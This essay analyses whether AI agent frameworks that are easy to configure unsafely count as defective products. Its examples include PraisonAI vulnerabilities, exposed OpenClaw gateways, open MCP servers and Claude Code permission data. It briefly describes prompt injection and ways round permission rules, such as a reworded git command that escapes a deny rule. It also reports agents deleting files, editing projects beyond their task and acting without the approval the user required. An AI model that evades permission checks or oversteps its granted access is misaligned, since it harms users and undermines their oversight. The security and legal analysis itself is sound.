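# Easy misconfigurability as a design defect in AI agent frameworks

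## Agent frameworks, their permission settings and the law of defective products

An AI agent framework is software that lets a language model act, such as by running commands, editing files, sending messages or using a person's accounts. On its own, a language model only produces text. The framework gives it tools, controls which of its actions go ahead, and keeps it running until the task is done. The agent's safety depends a good deal on the framework's settings. Some frameworks let a user turn off all permission requests by adding one flag to the start command, and some come with them already off.

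If an agent with loose permission settings deletes a company's files, the obvious person to blame is whoever chose the settings. But under product liability law, which makes producers pay for harm caused by defective goods, the supplier that makes the framework and puts it into circulation could also be liable. The legal question is whether a framework is defective in design because people can easily set it up unsafely, even when every setting works as the supplier intended.

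### How an agent acts

In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven such programs and describe an agent as a model plus a harness, the engineers' term for everything other than the model. The core of the harness is a loop. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. The model replies with either an answer or a request to use a tool. If the reply is a tool request, the harness carries it out and calls the model again with the result.

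The agent loop takes very little code. Mini-SWE-agent, a research program, has one tool and a core of roughly 100 lines, and its reported scores on a standard test of bug-fixing are in the same range as those of programs a thousand times larger. Most of the extra code in the larger programs is for safety, user experience and support for extensions. This matters legally because an agent can work without a permission system, so any checks it has are there because a supplier chose to include them and decided what form they would take.

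Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, to repair a failing test. The model cannot run the test itself. It produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool (here Bash, which runs typed commands) and supplies the input, `npm test`. Anthropic documents six checks that Claude Code then makes, in this order:

1. Hooks, which are scripts written by the deployer (the person or organisation that installs the framework and chooses its settings), run first and can refuse the call.
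2. If a deny rule matches the call, Claude Code blocks it.
3. If an ask rule matches, the call goes to a person for confirmation.
4. The permission mode, a global setting, comes next. In bypass mode Claude Code approves nearly every call that has got this far.
5. If an allow rule matches, the call goes ahead. So do some calls that the software itself treats as harmless, such as reading a file in the working folder.
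6. Anything still undecided goes to the person at the keyboard or, in an application built on top of Claude Code, to an approval function that the application's developer wrote.

If the call passes, Claude Code runs the command, returns the output to the model, and the loop goes round again.

Claude Code enforces the rules, with no involvement from the model that made the request. Written instructions can shape what the model attempts, but they do not change what Claude Code allows. This separation matters because outsiders can manipulate models. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, an email or a file that the agent will read, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. The makers of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, describe prompt injection as unsolved. They treat instructions to the model as soft guidance and rely on the settings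 for hard enforcement.

### Libraries and ready-made tools

People use "framework" for two kinds of software. LangChain and CrewAI are libraries that developers import into their own programs to build agents. CrewAI presents its product as a way for developers to build systems of several cooperating agents. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and OpenClaw are ready-made agents that users install and then instruct, through a terminal for the first two and through messaging services such as WhatsApp and Slack for OpenClaw.

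Here, "agent framework" covers both libraries and ready-made agents. LangChain, the company behind the library, uses "framework" only for libraries and calls ready-made agents harnesses, though it then defines a harness as a framework with the tools built in. Chase (2025), in *Agent Frameworks, Runtimes, and Harnesses*, concedes that the terms are murky and overlap. Barbaste and colleagues think the boundary was clear in 2025 but is now blurring, since developers can import several harnesses as libraries and library vendors have begun to ship harnesses.

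For liability, the remaining difference between a library and a ready-made tool is who made the choices. A developer who builds an agent with a library picks the agent's tools and decides where a person must approve its actions, and the library's supplier may never learn what the finished agent does. The supplier of a ready-made tool makes these choices in advance, and the user keeps or changes the settings. It is therefore easier to hold the supplier of Codex or OpenClaw responsible for an unsafe configuration than the supplier of LangChain.

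### The settings that matter for safety

An approval prompt is a request for a person's permission before the agent takes an action. For the test command above, Claude Code shows a short description, the command itself and up to four answers. These are a plain yes, a plain no, a yes that stops further prompts about `npm test` commands, and a yes that also switches to "auto mode", in which a classifier model reviews actions in the person's place. Anthropic explains that the third answer writes a rule into a settings file, and that for a command like this one the rule applies to every later session in the same code repository. A person answering prompts may therefore be configuring the tool without realizing it.

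Deployers can also write allow, ask and deny rules by hand. Deny rules override ask rules, and ask rules override allow rules, regardless of how specific each rule is. Command rules match text, so a rule that blocks commands beginning with `git push`, which uploads code, does not block `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. Anthropic warns that such a rule is not a security boundary around the program it names.

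Bypass mode lets an agent act without approval prompts or other permission checks. Suppliers tend to give it a frank name: `bypassPermissions` in Claude Code, YOLO in Google's Gemini CLI, and `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox` in Codex, with `--yolo` as the short form. The mode is useful when nobody is available to approve the agent's actions, such as when it runs overnight or as one step in an automated test system. Anthropic recommends it only inside an isolated environment where the agent can do no damage. Some bypass modes keep some restrictions. Claude Code still applies hooks and deny rules, and the YOLO mode in Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, still blocks a short list of catastrophic commands, such as formatting a disk.

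A careful user can still get the permissions wrong because of the order of the six checks. A developer might list file reading as the only allowed tool and also turn on bypass mode, expecting the agent only to read files. But Claude Code checks the mode before the allow rules, so it still approves commands and edits. The developer has to use deny rules to block them in that mode.

A sandbox is an enforced limit on the files, network addresses and programs the agent can reach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes the sandbox, which limits what Codex can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when Codex must stop and ask. OpenAI offers three main sandbox levels: read-only, writing within the current workspace, and full access. A user can turn off the prompts and keep the sandbox, so that the agent works unattended but within limits. The long flag quoted above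 removes both layers.

The second layer is worth having because agents can run scripts. A Claude Code deny rule on a folder stops the agent's own file tools and ordinary commands from writing there, but only the operating system can stop a script that opens the files itself. However, Barbaste and colleagues count sandboxes among the features that take the most work to build in the programs they examined, and found that some very large programs have none of their own. The makers of Pi, a deliberately small agent, left one out on principle, arguing that users would easily mistake a partial sandbox for a real barrier.

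The remaining settings control who can reach the agent and what the agent can reach. OpenClaw runs as a gateway, a program that stays on and listens for instructions. If its network binding is set to "loopback", the gateway accepts connections only from the same computer; wider bindings let other machines connect. A login requirement makes each caller present a token or a password. The gateway provides a route to credentials, including WhatsApp log-in files, Slack and Telegram tokens and the keys used to pay for the model, and a person who can steer the agent may be able to use or steal them. OpenClaw's makers describe most failures as "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked."

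These settings are more dangerous in combination. A gateway that other machines can reach is a limited risk if it requires a password, and so is one without a password that only its owner's laptop can reach. But if other machines can reach a gateway that has no password, and the prompts are left off, a stranger can run commands with access to the owner's accounts. An "unsafe configuration" will often be a combination of this kind. Users may find it hard to notice because each setting can look tolerable by itself, and a court may find it hard to attribute to any single choice by the supplier.

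### Product liability in outline

American law gives an injured person two main routes to compensation, negligence and strict liability. Negligence is the general route, and according to Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, it requires the claimant to prove that the developer or user of an AI agent failed to act as a reasonable person would. Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove fault, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, and the maker's carefulness is no defence. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, sees an advantage for AI cases in examining the product instead of developers' often opaque practices. It is much easier to inspect a flag or a prompt on a screen than to find out what the supplier's engineers knew and discussed before release.

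Strict product liability developed in the mid-twentieth century in response to mass production. Its classic statement is section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, adopted in the 1960s by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Restatements do not bind courts, but the vast majority of states adopted this section, according to CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter in an open casebook. The section makes a commercial seller liable for physical harm to people or property from a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer". As quoted in Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Strict Liability Defined* (2016), it holds the seller liable even after exercising "all possible care", but requires that the product reach the user "without substantial change in the condition in which it is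 sold". A supplier of software with settings will want to argue that turning off the safeguards is such a change.

Section 402A did not distinguish between kinds of defect. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, in its 1998 volume on products, replaced it with three categories, which section 2 defines:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, usually in one copy or one batch. Sharkey's example is a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline crack. The software equivalent would be a corrupted download.
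- A design defect lies in the plan itself, so every copy shares it.
- A warning defect is a failure to give adequate instructions or to tell users about risks that are not obvious.

A claim that a permission system is too easy to loosen is a design-defect claim. Every copy of Codex, for example, deliberately includes the same bypass flag. A claim about warnings is also possible, but it will often be weak against a supplier that put "dangerously" in the flag's name.

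Under Section 2, as CALI reproduces it, a product must have been defective at the time of sale or distribution, but a deployer usually creates the unsafe configuration later. Unless the framework ships with that configuration, the claimant must therefore show more than that the configuration caused the damage. The claimant must also show that the design was already defective when it left the supplier, because it made the unsafe configuration so easy to reach.

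American courts use two tests for design defects. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits, usually judged against a safer alternative. The risk-utility test has become more common, and Clune (2024) reports in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* that about half the states have abolished or restricted the consumer-expectation test. This shift brings American design claims closer to negligence than the term "strict liability" suggests, because asking whether a safer design was worth its cost is similar to asking whether the designer was reasonable. The European Union has its own strict liability regime, which judges a product by the safety a person is entitled to expect.

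### Who is bringing the claim

Whether easy misconfigurability counts as a design defect may depend on who was harmed. A consumer who installs OpenClaw to handle messages may never have heard of loopback, and has little way to judge what changing the network binding will do. A professional developer who types a flag containing the word "dangerously" can hardly claim to be surprised. Herbosch argues that users should answer for harm in proportion to their capacity to make informed decisions about deployment, a principle that fits both cases. But expertise is not the only factor, because the same developer may have saved a dozen permanent rules while clicking through prompts late in the day and be unable to list them.

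An agent can harm third parties who had no say in how it was set up, such as a client whose documents it deleted or a firm whose server it damaged while working for somebody else. These people never saw the prompt, the flag or the documentation, so a warning addressed to the user did nothing to protect them. American courts have long let such people sue. Sharkey traces the change to *MacPherson v. Buick*, the early twentieth-century case after which even a pedestrian hit by a defective car could sue its manufacturer, and a later opinion reprinted by Open Textbooks for Hong Kong extends section 402A to bystanders whose injury was reasonably foreseeable. A supplier can still argue that the deployer caused the accident by loosening the settings, but not that the bystander accepted the risk.

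## What makes software easy to misconfigure, and the argument that this is a defect

Software is easy to misconfigure if ordinary set-up or use readily leads to an unsafe configuration. "Ordinary" means following the instructions, copying the sample file or clicking through the prompts. A configuration is unsafe if the agent, or a stranger steering it, can do serious damage without a person or an enforced limit to stop it. "Readily" is difficult to define because someone determined enough can set up almost any program dangerously, and the definition has to separate designs that lead people into danger from designs that merely permit it.

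### A login check that shipped switched off

PraisonAI, an open-source framework for building teams of agents, included a small web server through which other programs could start those agents. In May 2026 the server entered the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-44338. The cause was a default setting rather than a bug, since the server had a login check that worked as its developers wrote it. According to GitHub's advisory, which OSV's *GHSA-6rmh-7xcm-cpxj* (2026) reproduces, the source code contained the lines `AUTH_ENABLED = False` and `AUTH_TOKEN = None`, and the checking function approved every caller as long as the first value stayed false, which the advisory describes as "fail open by design".

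A second default made the first one dangerous. When a deployer started the server directly, it listened on 0.0.0.0, so it accepted connections from any machine that could reach it. Anyone who connected could run the deployer's workflow repeatedly, at the deployer's expense. Callers could not give the agents new instructions, because the server ignored the content of their messages and ran the workflow as configured. The possible harm therefore depended on what the workflow could do. GitHub scored the severity at 7.3 out of 10.

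PraisonAI also offered a command that generated a similar server, again with the login check off by default. The generator's default address was loopback, which would have kept other machines out. But the supplier's sample configuration file recommended 0.0.0.0 with no login, so a deployer who copied it got a server that other machines could reach without logging in. A follow-up advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-465* (2026), adds that the command printed no warning and that the generated server passed callers' input to the agents. Its severity score is 9.8. OSV lists the original server as fixed in version 4.6.34 and the generator as fixed in 4.6.40.

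PraisonAI's developers already knew how to make a safer server. By the time of the first advisory, they had added a command that accepted connections only from the same computer and let the deployer require a key, but they left the old server in the package.

### Other routes to an unsafe configuration

MITRE, a non-profit organisation, maintains a standard list of software weaknesses, and GitHub filed the PraisonAI server under one of its entries, *CWE-1188*. The entry covers products with an insecure default that the supplier expects the installer or administrator to change. MITRE explains that developers often choose open defaults to make a product easy to use immediately, assuming that the administrator can or should change them. The list has no legal force, but it classes an insecure default as a weakness in the product, even though an administrator could have corrected it.

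Sometimes the protection exists but the deployer has to switch it on. PraisonAI had a separate "call server" that could check callers against a secret token, but in the version that OSV's *PYSEC-2026-466* describes, it did no login check if the deployer never set a token. The supplier's defense that the protection was available is weak if nothing on the screen tells the deployer that it is off.

A later version of the call server required a token, but a deployer could turn off the login check by setting one environment variable, a named value that a program reads when it starts. Wiz's *GHSA-8ccj-p46r-jwqq* notes that the program's own error message suggested this, which made the setting likely to turn up in live systems. Someone reading that message is usually trying to get the server to start, and this unsafe setting was the quickest fix shown.

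Bypass flags belong here too, and people use them partly to avoid frequent prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. Because these are all reports of harm, they cannot show how often people use bypass mode without trouble. They do fit MITRE's *CWE-655*, a weakness in which a protection is so inconvenient that well-meaning users disable it.

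A setting can also have a hidden effect or a misleading name. MITRE's *CWE-446* covers interfaces that lead users to believe a security feature is on when it is not. PraisonAI's JavaScript package had a "network-isolated" mode, which its command-line tool listed as "No network access". According to GitLab's *GHSA-gqmf-56h7-rrpf* (2026), the mode only instructed programs to send their traffic through a proxy that did not work, and programs that did not use the proxy connected as usual.

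In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) found a milder case when they tried out five commercial agents. Anthropic's Claude chatbot lets users set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude sometimes acted without asking, for instance to create an email draft. A draft does little harm, but the user had picked a stricter setting than "Always allow" and could stop this behaviour only by revoking access to the tool.

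Each "always allow" answer permits the agent to do a little more, so there may be no single moment at which the configuration becomes unsafe. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed 21 agent products and described limits that these answers steadily widen, with no principled way to narrow them again.

Users' answers to permission requests may not reflect real decisions either. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who went on to the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests were so alike that "I stopped caring". The respondents were volunteers describing their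 own behaviour, and the researchers suspect that the 33.6% figure is too low. They conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so suppliers should not treat it as a settled preference, which is what a tool does when it turns those approvals into permanent rules.

### Bugs, model errors, attacks and plainly dangerous tools

PraisonAI's call server also had a coding bug, meaning a failure to build what its developers intended. The developers tried to limit the no-login option to servers that could be reached only from the computer they ran on. But Rapid7's *CVE-2026-61435* explains that the program took the server's address from a line in the caller's request, so a remote caller could put the local address there and get in. A supplier can defend an open default as convenient or a bypass flag as useful, but no supplier would defend this bug as a design. The "network-isolated"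 mode is a borderline case because its developers may have believed it worked.

A model error is a bad choice by the model within the permissions it has. A practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it also changed others. The model made the mistake, but the permissions determined how far it could spread. An incident can result from both model error and misconfiguration, and a claimant would need to show what a tighter configuration would have prevented.

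Attackers can exploit unsafe configurations they didn't create. Kiteworks' *When AI Agents Ship Insecure by Default* reports research by the security firm Sysdig, which saw a scanner begin probing for the PraisonAI weakness 3 hours and 44 minutes after GitHub published its advisory. Whoever ran the scanner is responsible for what they did with the results, but the open servers were there to find because of PraisonAI's defaults.

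Finally, software is easy to misconfigure only if it has a safer configuration that ordinary users miss or accidentally leave. Some openly dangerous tools have none. A program for erasing disks is dangerous however its owner sets it up. If a supplier openly offers an agent with no permission prompts and no sandbox, users have no such protections to misconfigure. A critic can still argue that the agent should have had them, but that is a complaint about missing safeguards rather than easy misconfigurability.

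### Measuring how easy it is

Four measures help to give "readily" some content.

- **Steps from safe to unsafe.** Count from the product as delivered, along the path that the supplier's instructions suggest. An unsafe default is zero steps away. A step that the program itself proposes, as the call server's error message did, should count for less than one that the user has to look up.
- **Visibility of the change.** The user should be able to tell that a protection has gone, both when it goes and a week later.
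- **Ease of undoing it.** Michael and Roesner found that users of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, could not withdraw access to a folder within the app. New sessions started without the permission, but an old session still had it if the user reopened it.
- **Extent of possible harm.** This covers what the agent can reach in the unsafe state, and whether anyone can reverse the damage.

Expected harm from a setting is roughly *p* × *t* × *h*, where *p* is the chance that a user ends up in the unsafe state, *t* is how long they stay there, and *h* is the expected harm per day while they do. The number of steps affects *p*, the ease of undoing the change affects *t*, and visibility affects both. The extent of possible harm affects *h*. These factors would be hard to quantify, but comparing two designs that differ in one feature requires only judging which factor changes and in which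 direction.

Three hypothetical coding agents differ in how one flag works. Tool A asks before each command and runs inside a sandbox limited to the project folder. Its flag turns off the prompts for the current session, but the sandbox remains in place and a red notice stays on the screen. Tool B is identical except that it saves the flag in the project's settings file. Tool C is identical to Tool A except that the flag also removes the sandbox.

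| | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to the unsafe state | One | One for the first user, none for the next | One |
| Visibility | Red notice | Red notice | Red notice |
| Undoing it | Close the session | Find and edit the file | Close the session |
| Extent of harm | Project folder | Project folder | Everything the user's account can reach |

The first user of each tool types the same flag and sees the same notice, so a test that only counted steps would not detect the differences. In Tool B, the unsafe state lasts longer, and a colleague who opens the project next month inherits it without choosing it. In Tool C, a user who only wanted fewer interruptions also loses the limit on damage. Both suppliers could fix their tools without removing the flag. Tool B's supplier could make the setting expire, and Tool C's supplier could use two flags instead of one.

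The server that PraisonAI's generator produced from the sample file does badly on almost every measure. Copying the sample was enough to make the server unsafe, and no warning appeared. Deployers could fix this easily, but only if they knew about the problem. The harm could include anything the agents were able to do, plus the bill for running the model.

### The argument in five premises

The case for calling such a design legally defective runs as follows.

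1. The framework is a product with a responsible supplier.
2. The unsafe configuration is a foreseeable use of it.
3. A safer design was available at acceptable cost.
4. Warnings do not make up for the absence of that design.
5. The deployer's choice does not remove the supplier's responsibility.

Therefore the design is defective.

A claimant has to establish the middle three premises for a particular setting in a particular framework, so the argument cannot show that agent frameworks, or even bypass modes, are defective in general. It is strong against PraisonAI's generator and weak against Tool A, because it is hard to name a safer design for Tool A that would still let the agent work unattended.

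A supplier can dispute the first premise by arguing that giving away source code for anyone to copy and change is neither supplying a product nor making a sale. PraisonAI is the clearest example of a bad default, but it is open source, so it may also be one of the harder examples to bring within the law.

The second premise, foreseeability, cannot establish a defect on its own because it is so easy to satisfy. PraisonAI's own sample file recommended the unsafe configuration, and the makers of bypass modes know why people want them. Suppliers will say that every general-purpose tool can be set up badly. An administrator can run a database without a password, and an ordinary command line will delete a user's files on request. If foreseeability were enough, all powerful software would be suspect, so the third premise has to separate defective designs from merely powerful ones.

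Lawyers call the safer design in that premise a reasonable alternative design. Under the risk-utility test, according to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), the claimant must show that this alternative was safer than the design on the market, economically feasible, and practical. This requirement raises the most serious objection to the whole argument, which is that developers want configurability. Among the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 56.1% wanted finer control over permissions or resources. Michael and Roesner argue that the right permissions depend on the user and the context, so no single policy fits everyone. Tight defaults also get in the way of work. Moltis, for example, is an agent that runs its commands in a sandbox with no network access by default. According to Moltis' *Trusted Network Mode*, this default breaks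 any task that needs to install packages or fetch data.

But an alternative design need not remove choices. Moltis offers a middle setting that lets the agent reach only approved sites, which gives users three options instead of two. The developers who want finer controls are asking for something similar, although users could misconfigure each new control too.

A claimant would still need evidence that the alternative design works. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules participants wrote in advance blocked less overreach than approval of each action, whether by the participant or by an automated reviewer, so a court would have been wrong to assume that written rules were the safer design for that group.

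A supplier can object to the fourth premise by pointing to the frank names of the bypass flags, but this is a poor defense of the prompts. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 31 of the 290 reports involved prompts that gave the user too little information. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, yet approving it allows whatever code the script contains. A misnamed setting is even worse for users because its label falsely implies that they are safe.

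The supplier can object to the last premise that liability would make it the insurer of careless customers, who know far better than it does what their agents can reach. This objection is strongest when the deployer made a real decision, such as typing a bypass flag on a machine full of client data, and much weaker when the deployer copied the supplier's sample file. In either case, the premise is only that the deployer's choice does not automatically reduce the supplier's share of the loss to zero, not that the supplier must bear all of it.

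## How agent tools are set by default and how users change the settings

The argument's second premise, that the unsafe configuration is a foreseeable use, is a claim about what people do. Source code and version histories show the default settings of agent tools. Internet scans show how many deployers have left these tools open to strangers, and Anthropic has published figures on how its users change their settings.

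### Where coding agents start

In July 2026, Barbaste and colleagues compared the safety controls of eleven programs. Two of the best-known had almost opposite default settings. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, allows most actions inside the project folder. It asks for approval before the agent touches files outside that folder or reads a `.env` file (where developers often keep passwords and keys), and when the agent gets stuck repeating itself. It has no list of dangerous commands and no sandbox. OpenCode analyses each command to see which files it names, so it can catch an attempt to delete a folder outside the project. But like Claude Code's deny rules, this check cannot stop a script that opens the files itself.

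Codex uses the operating system to limit what the agent can do. On Linux, its sandbox makes most of the disk read-only and cuts off the network. A few sensitive folders, such as the one that holds the project's version history, stay read-only even inside the area where the agent may write. Codex has equivalents for macOS and Windows. By default, Codex users therefore have an enforced limit, while OpenCode users have only rules about the text of commands.

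The other programs vary just as much. The table shows seven of the eleven as they stood in July.

| Tool | What happens before an action | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Rules allow, forbid or ask | Built in |
| Gemini CLI | Asks about each tool call | Built in |
| Claude Code | Rules and a classifier settle some calls; the user decides the rest | Optional |
| Mistral Vibe | Allows common read-only commands and asks about most others | None |
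| OpenCode | Allows most actions inside the project | None |
| Pi | Runs its built-in tools without asking | None, but extensions can add one |
| Mini-SWE-agent | Runs commands without asking, unless the user turns on confirmation | Optional |

A tool with permissive defaults can still be carefully designed. If a user tells OpenCode to "always allow" a `git commit` command, the permission covers later commits but not all other git commands. OpenCode's developers have also written a second permission system that denies actions by default. Barbaste and colleagues list no sandbox for OpenClaw, but its documentation includes settings for one that uses Docker, which runs software in isolated containers.

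Suppliers can also change a default after people have installed the tool. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode from 14 August, with a classifier in place of approval prompts. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic switched users who had never picked a default to auto mode and notified them. Those who had picked one kept it, though some saw a one-time offer to switch. Anthropic defends the change as a safety improvement, citing an experiment in which the classifier caught far more of the dangerous commands than human reviewers did.

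A supplier's ability to change defaults after installation complicates the rule that a product must be defective when it leaves the supplier. A toaster's maker has no control over the toaster once it is sold, but Anthropic was still choosing the default for people who had installed Claude Code months earlier. A supplier with that much control will find it harder to argue that it could not control the configuration.

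### Libraries leave the limits to the developer

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, asked what the default configuration of an agent library would prevent if an attacker fully controlled the model. They examined LangGraph (a library from LangChain), CrewAI and AutoGen, along with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. They considered four attacks:

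- tricking an agent into misusing access that it legitimately has
- stealing a credential and using it from another machine
- getting an agent to take more access than its task needs
- taking over a helper agent that has inherited all of the main agent's access.

By default, the three libraries prevented none of these. MCP partly limits the second, because each of its access tokens works with only one server.

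The evidence is weaker than a four-way comparison suggests, because Dantuluri and Sundi ran only LangGraph, with a script standing in for the model. They inspected the code that runs tools in CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the specification for MCP. Their company, VotalAI, also sells a product that fills the gap they describe. However, they cite independent work with a similar conclusion about an overlapping set of libraries.

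Even if the finding is right, it barely supports the second premise. None of the three libraries is presented as controlling what an agent is authorised to do. That is the developer's responsibility, so the complaint is about missing safeguards rather than easy misconfigurability.

### The OpenClaw exposure

OpenClaw is a better test because it is a ready-made tool that thousands of people made reachable from the internet within weeks. On 31 January 2026, the internet-scanning company Censys counted over 21,000 reachable instances. SecurityScorecard, which rates organisations' security, counted 40,214 and later over 135,000.

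Counts like these come from sending requests to addresses across the public internet and searching the replies for features that identify a program. A match shows that a gateway is reachable, but the gateway may still require a password before it accepts commands. Totals also depend on whether the company counts machines or services, and on how long it keeps an entry after a machine goes offline. The rise from 21,000 to 135,000 may therefore reflect different counting as well as more users, and none of the three figures measures how many agents a stranger could control.

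Accounts of the episode disagree about whether OpenClaw's gateway listened on all network interfaces by default or only on the local machine. If it listened on all interfaces, the supplier shipped an unsafe default. If it listened only locally, users opened it to the network themselves, and what matters is how easily they could do so by mistake.

The project's current documentation supports the second account for ordinary computers. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* gives loopback as their default, and OpenClaw's *Network* calls the design "loopback first". Current pages cannot prove what the default was in January, but a Chinese-language tutorial online by 4 February, *openclaw gateway的网络绑定模式*, also suggests it was loopback. Its sample configuration sets the binding to loopback, and its diagram places the gateway at 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself. A sample file is weak evidence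 of a default, but no version of the project's documentation cited here gives an open default for an ordinary computer.

The confusion may come partly from two smaller components that, according to OpenClaw's *Changelog* (2026), listened on all interfaces until version 2026.2.9. These were a separate server for web pages made by the agent and a receiver for Telegram messages. The developers then moved both to loopback and labelled this a breaking change to default behaviour. Before then, someone who scanned an OpenClaw machine could have found an open port that the owner had never chosen to open, even if the gateway was closed.

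The defaults for containers are also confusing, because two versions of OpenClaw's configuration page describe them differently. In one, the gateway listens on loopback inside a Docker container, where outside traffic cannot reach it, and users are told to choose a wider binding or share the host's network. In the other, the gateway detects the container and listens on 0.0.0.0 unless the user sets a different binding. The second version is probably newer, because it matches the current *Network exposure* page, and the release notes for *openclaw 2026.5.10-beta.5* (2026) already refer to a separate binding default for containers.

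OpenClaw's gateway was most likely closed by default on ordinary computers in January, and the owners of many reachable gateways had probably opened them. If so, OpenClaw is mainly an example of a mistake that is easy to make, with a bad default in two less important components.

The login settings made that mistake worse. According to the changelog for version 2026.1.29, the developers removed a login mode called "none" and the "off" choice in the set-up program, and the gateway is "now fail-closed", meaning that it refuses connections if no login is configured. The word "now" implies that earlier versions could run without a login. A gateway running that way relied mainly on loopback for protection, and an owner who widened the binding removed that protection.

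Owners had ordinary reasons to make the gateway reachable from other machines. People want to use OpenClaw from a phone or leave it running on a rented server, and the same January release added guides for hosting it with DigitalOcean, Google, Oracle and others. Some hosting services cannot work with a loopback-only gateway. E2B's *openclaw gateway*, for example, tells customers to start the gateway with `--bind lan` because E2B's system for forwarding traffic requires it. The instructions also include a flag for token login, so a customer who follows them in full gets a reachable gateway that still requires a credential, but leaving out that one flag makes the setup unsafe.

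A gateway could also become reachable without any change to its binding. Many people run a reverse proxy, a program that receives outside traffic and passes it to another program on the same computer. Every request then appears to come from the local machine. GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026) describes a resulting flaw in the part of OpenClaw that received messages from BlueBubbles, a bridge to Apple's iMessage. OpenClaw treated local requests there as already authenticated, so a stranger who could reach the proxy could skip the password. An owner could therefore have been exposed even with the gateway bound to loopback and a password set.

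Owners can also misjudge what their firewall blocks. Docker sends traffic for a published port through its own forwarding rules, so a firewall that covers only the computer's ordinary incoming traffic may not block it. To address this, OpenClaw's documentation gives users ten extra firewall rules to paste into a system file.

OpenClaw's developers responded quickly. The January release, which its version number dates to two days before the Censys count, added a warning for gateways exposed without a login. The warning is also evidence against the supplier, because it shows that the developers knew by late January that people were running the gateway this way. The gateway now refuses to start without a login if other machines can reach it, and set-up creates a token even for local use. Version 2026.2.19 let users choose "none" as the login setting again, but only for gateways that other machines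 cannot reach. Owners who had not updated from an earlier version would have had neither the warning nor the login requirement.

### Tool servers that anyone can use

The same kind of exposure is common among MCP servers, the programs that give agents access to tools such as databases and online accounts. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 3,233 of 7,973 confirmed servers (40.55%) let any caller use their tools without logging in. The researchers found 28,715 candidates in two databases of internet scans, sent each one the protocol's opening message, and kept those that answered correctly. When they checked a random 100 of the confirmed servers by hand, only one was a false match. Almost three quarters of the candidates had failed the protocol test, so exposure counts that rely on matching alone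 should be treated with care.

Most of the open servers sampled were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one was a company's customer database, meant for internal use. Anyone who connected could query over 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The 40.55% figure therefore overstates how many servers are dangerous, but some of the open ones are serious mistakes.

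*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that 91.8% of the 414 servers tested in July 2026 lacked OAuth, a standard that lets users grant a program access to their accounts. But a server without OAuth may still require a login. In Zhou and colleagues' count, 29% of servers used a fixed token or key instead. Padilla's finding that 687 tools could run shell commands without access controls is more worrying, because a stranger who can run commands can usually do much more than read records. He also found that 41.6% of the servers he confirmed in one round had disappeared three days later, so many were probably short-lived experiments.

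The servers are open partly because the protocol's first version, in November 2024, did not require a login for remote servers. This reflected its origins as a way to connect programs on one computer. Later versions added rules for OAuth, though Padilla describes it as still optional. Common hosting services also give a server a public address without requiring a login. A developer can therefore upload a server that was harmless on a laptop and make it publicly accessible without changing a security setting.

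These servers show how readily people put unprotected agent tools online, but they are not agent frameworks. The person who wrote the server often also deployed it, and MCP itself is a specification, so a claimant would struggle to find a separate supplier to blame.

### How users loosen the settings

The best usage data comes from Anthropic, which has reported that new Claude Code users ran the agent with full auto-approval in about 20% of their sessions, compared with over 40% among users who had reached 750 sessions. Some of the experienced users may have learned which tasks the agent could safely do unsupervised. The difference may also arise partly because people who dislike giving an agent so much freedom stop using the tool before their 750th session.

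Anthropic's figures for June 2026, from before it changed the default, cover several ways of avoiding prompts:

- 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands.
- 62% had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.
- 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

The rules are more permissive than they look. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter, a program such as Python or Node that runs code. The rule `Bash(python:*)`, for example, names only one program but allows any script that the agent writes in Python. Anthropic considers such rules essentially equivalent to allowing everything. It does not make clear whether the percentages are of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. In the first case, almost half of active command-line users had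 given the agent free use of the shell, and in the second, about a quarter had.

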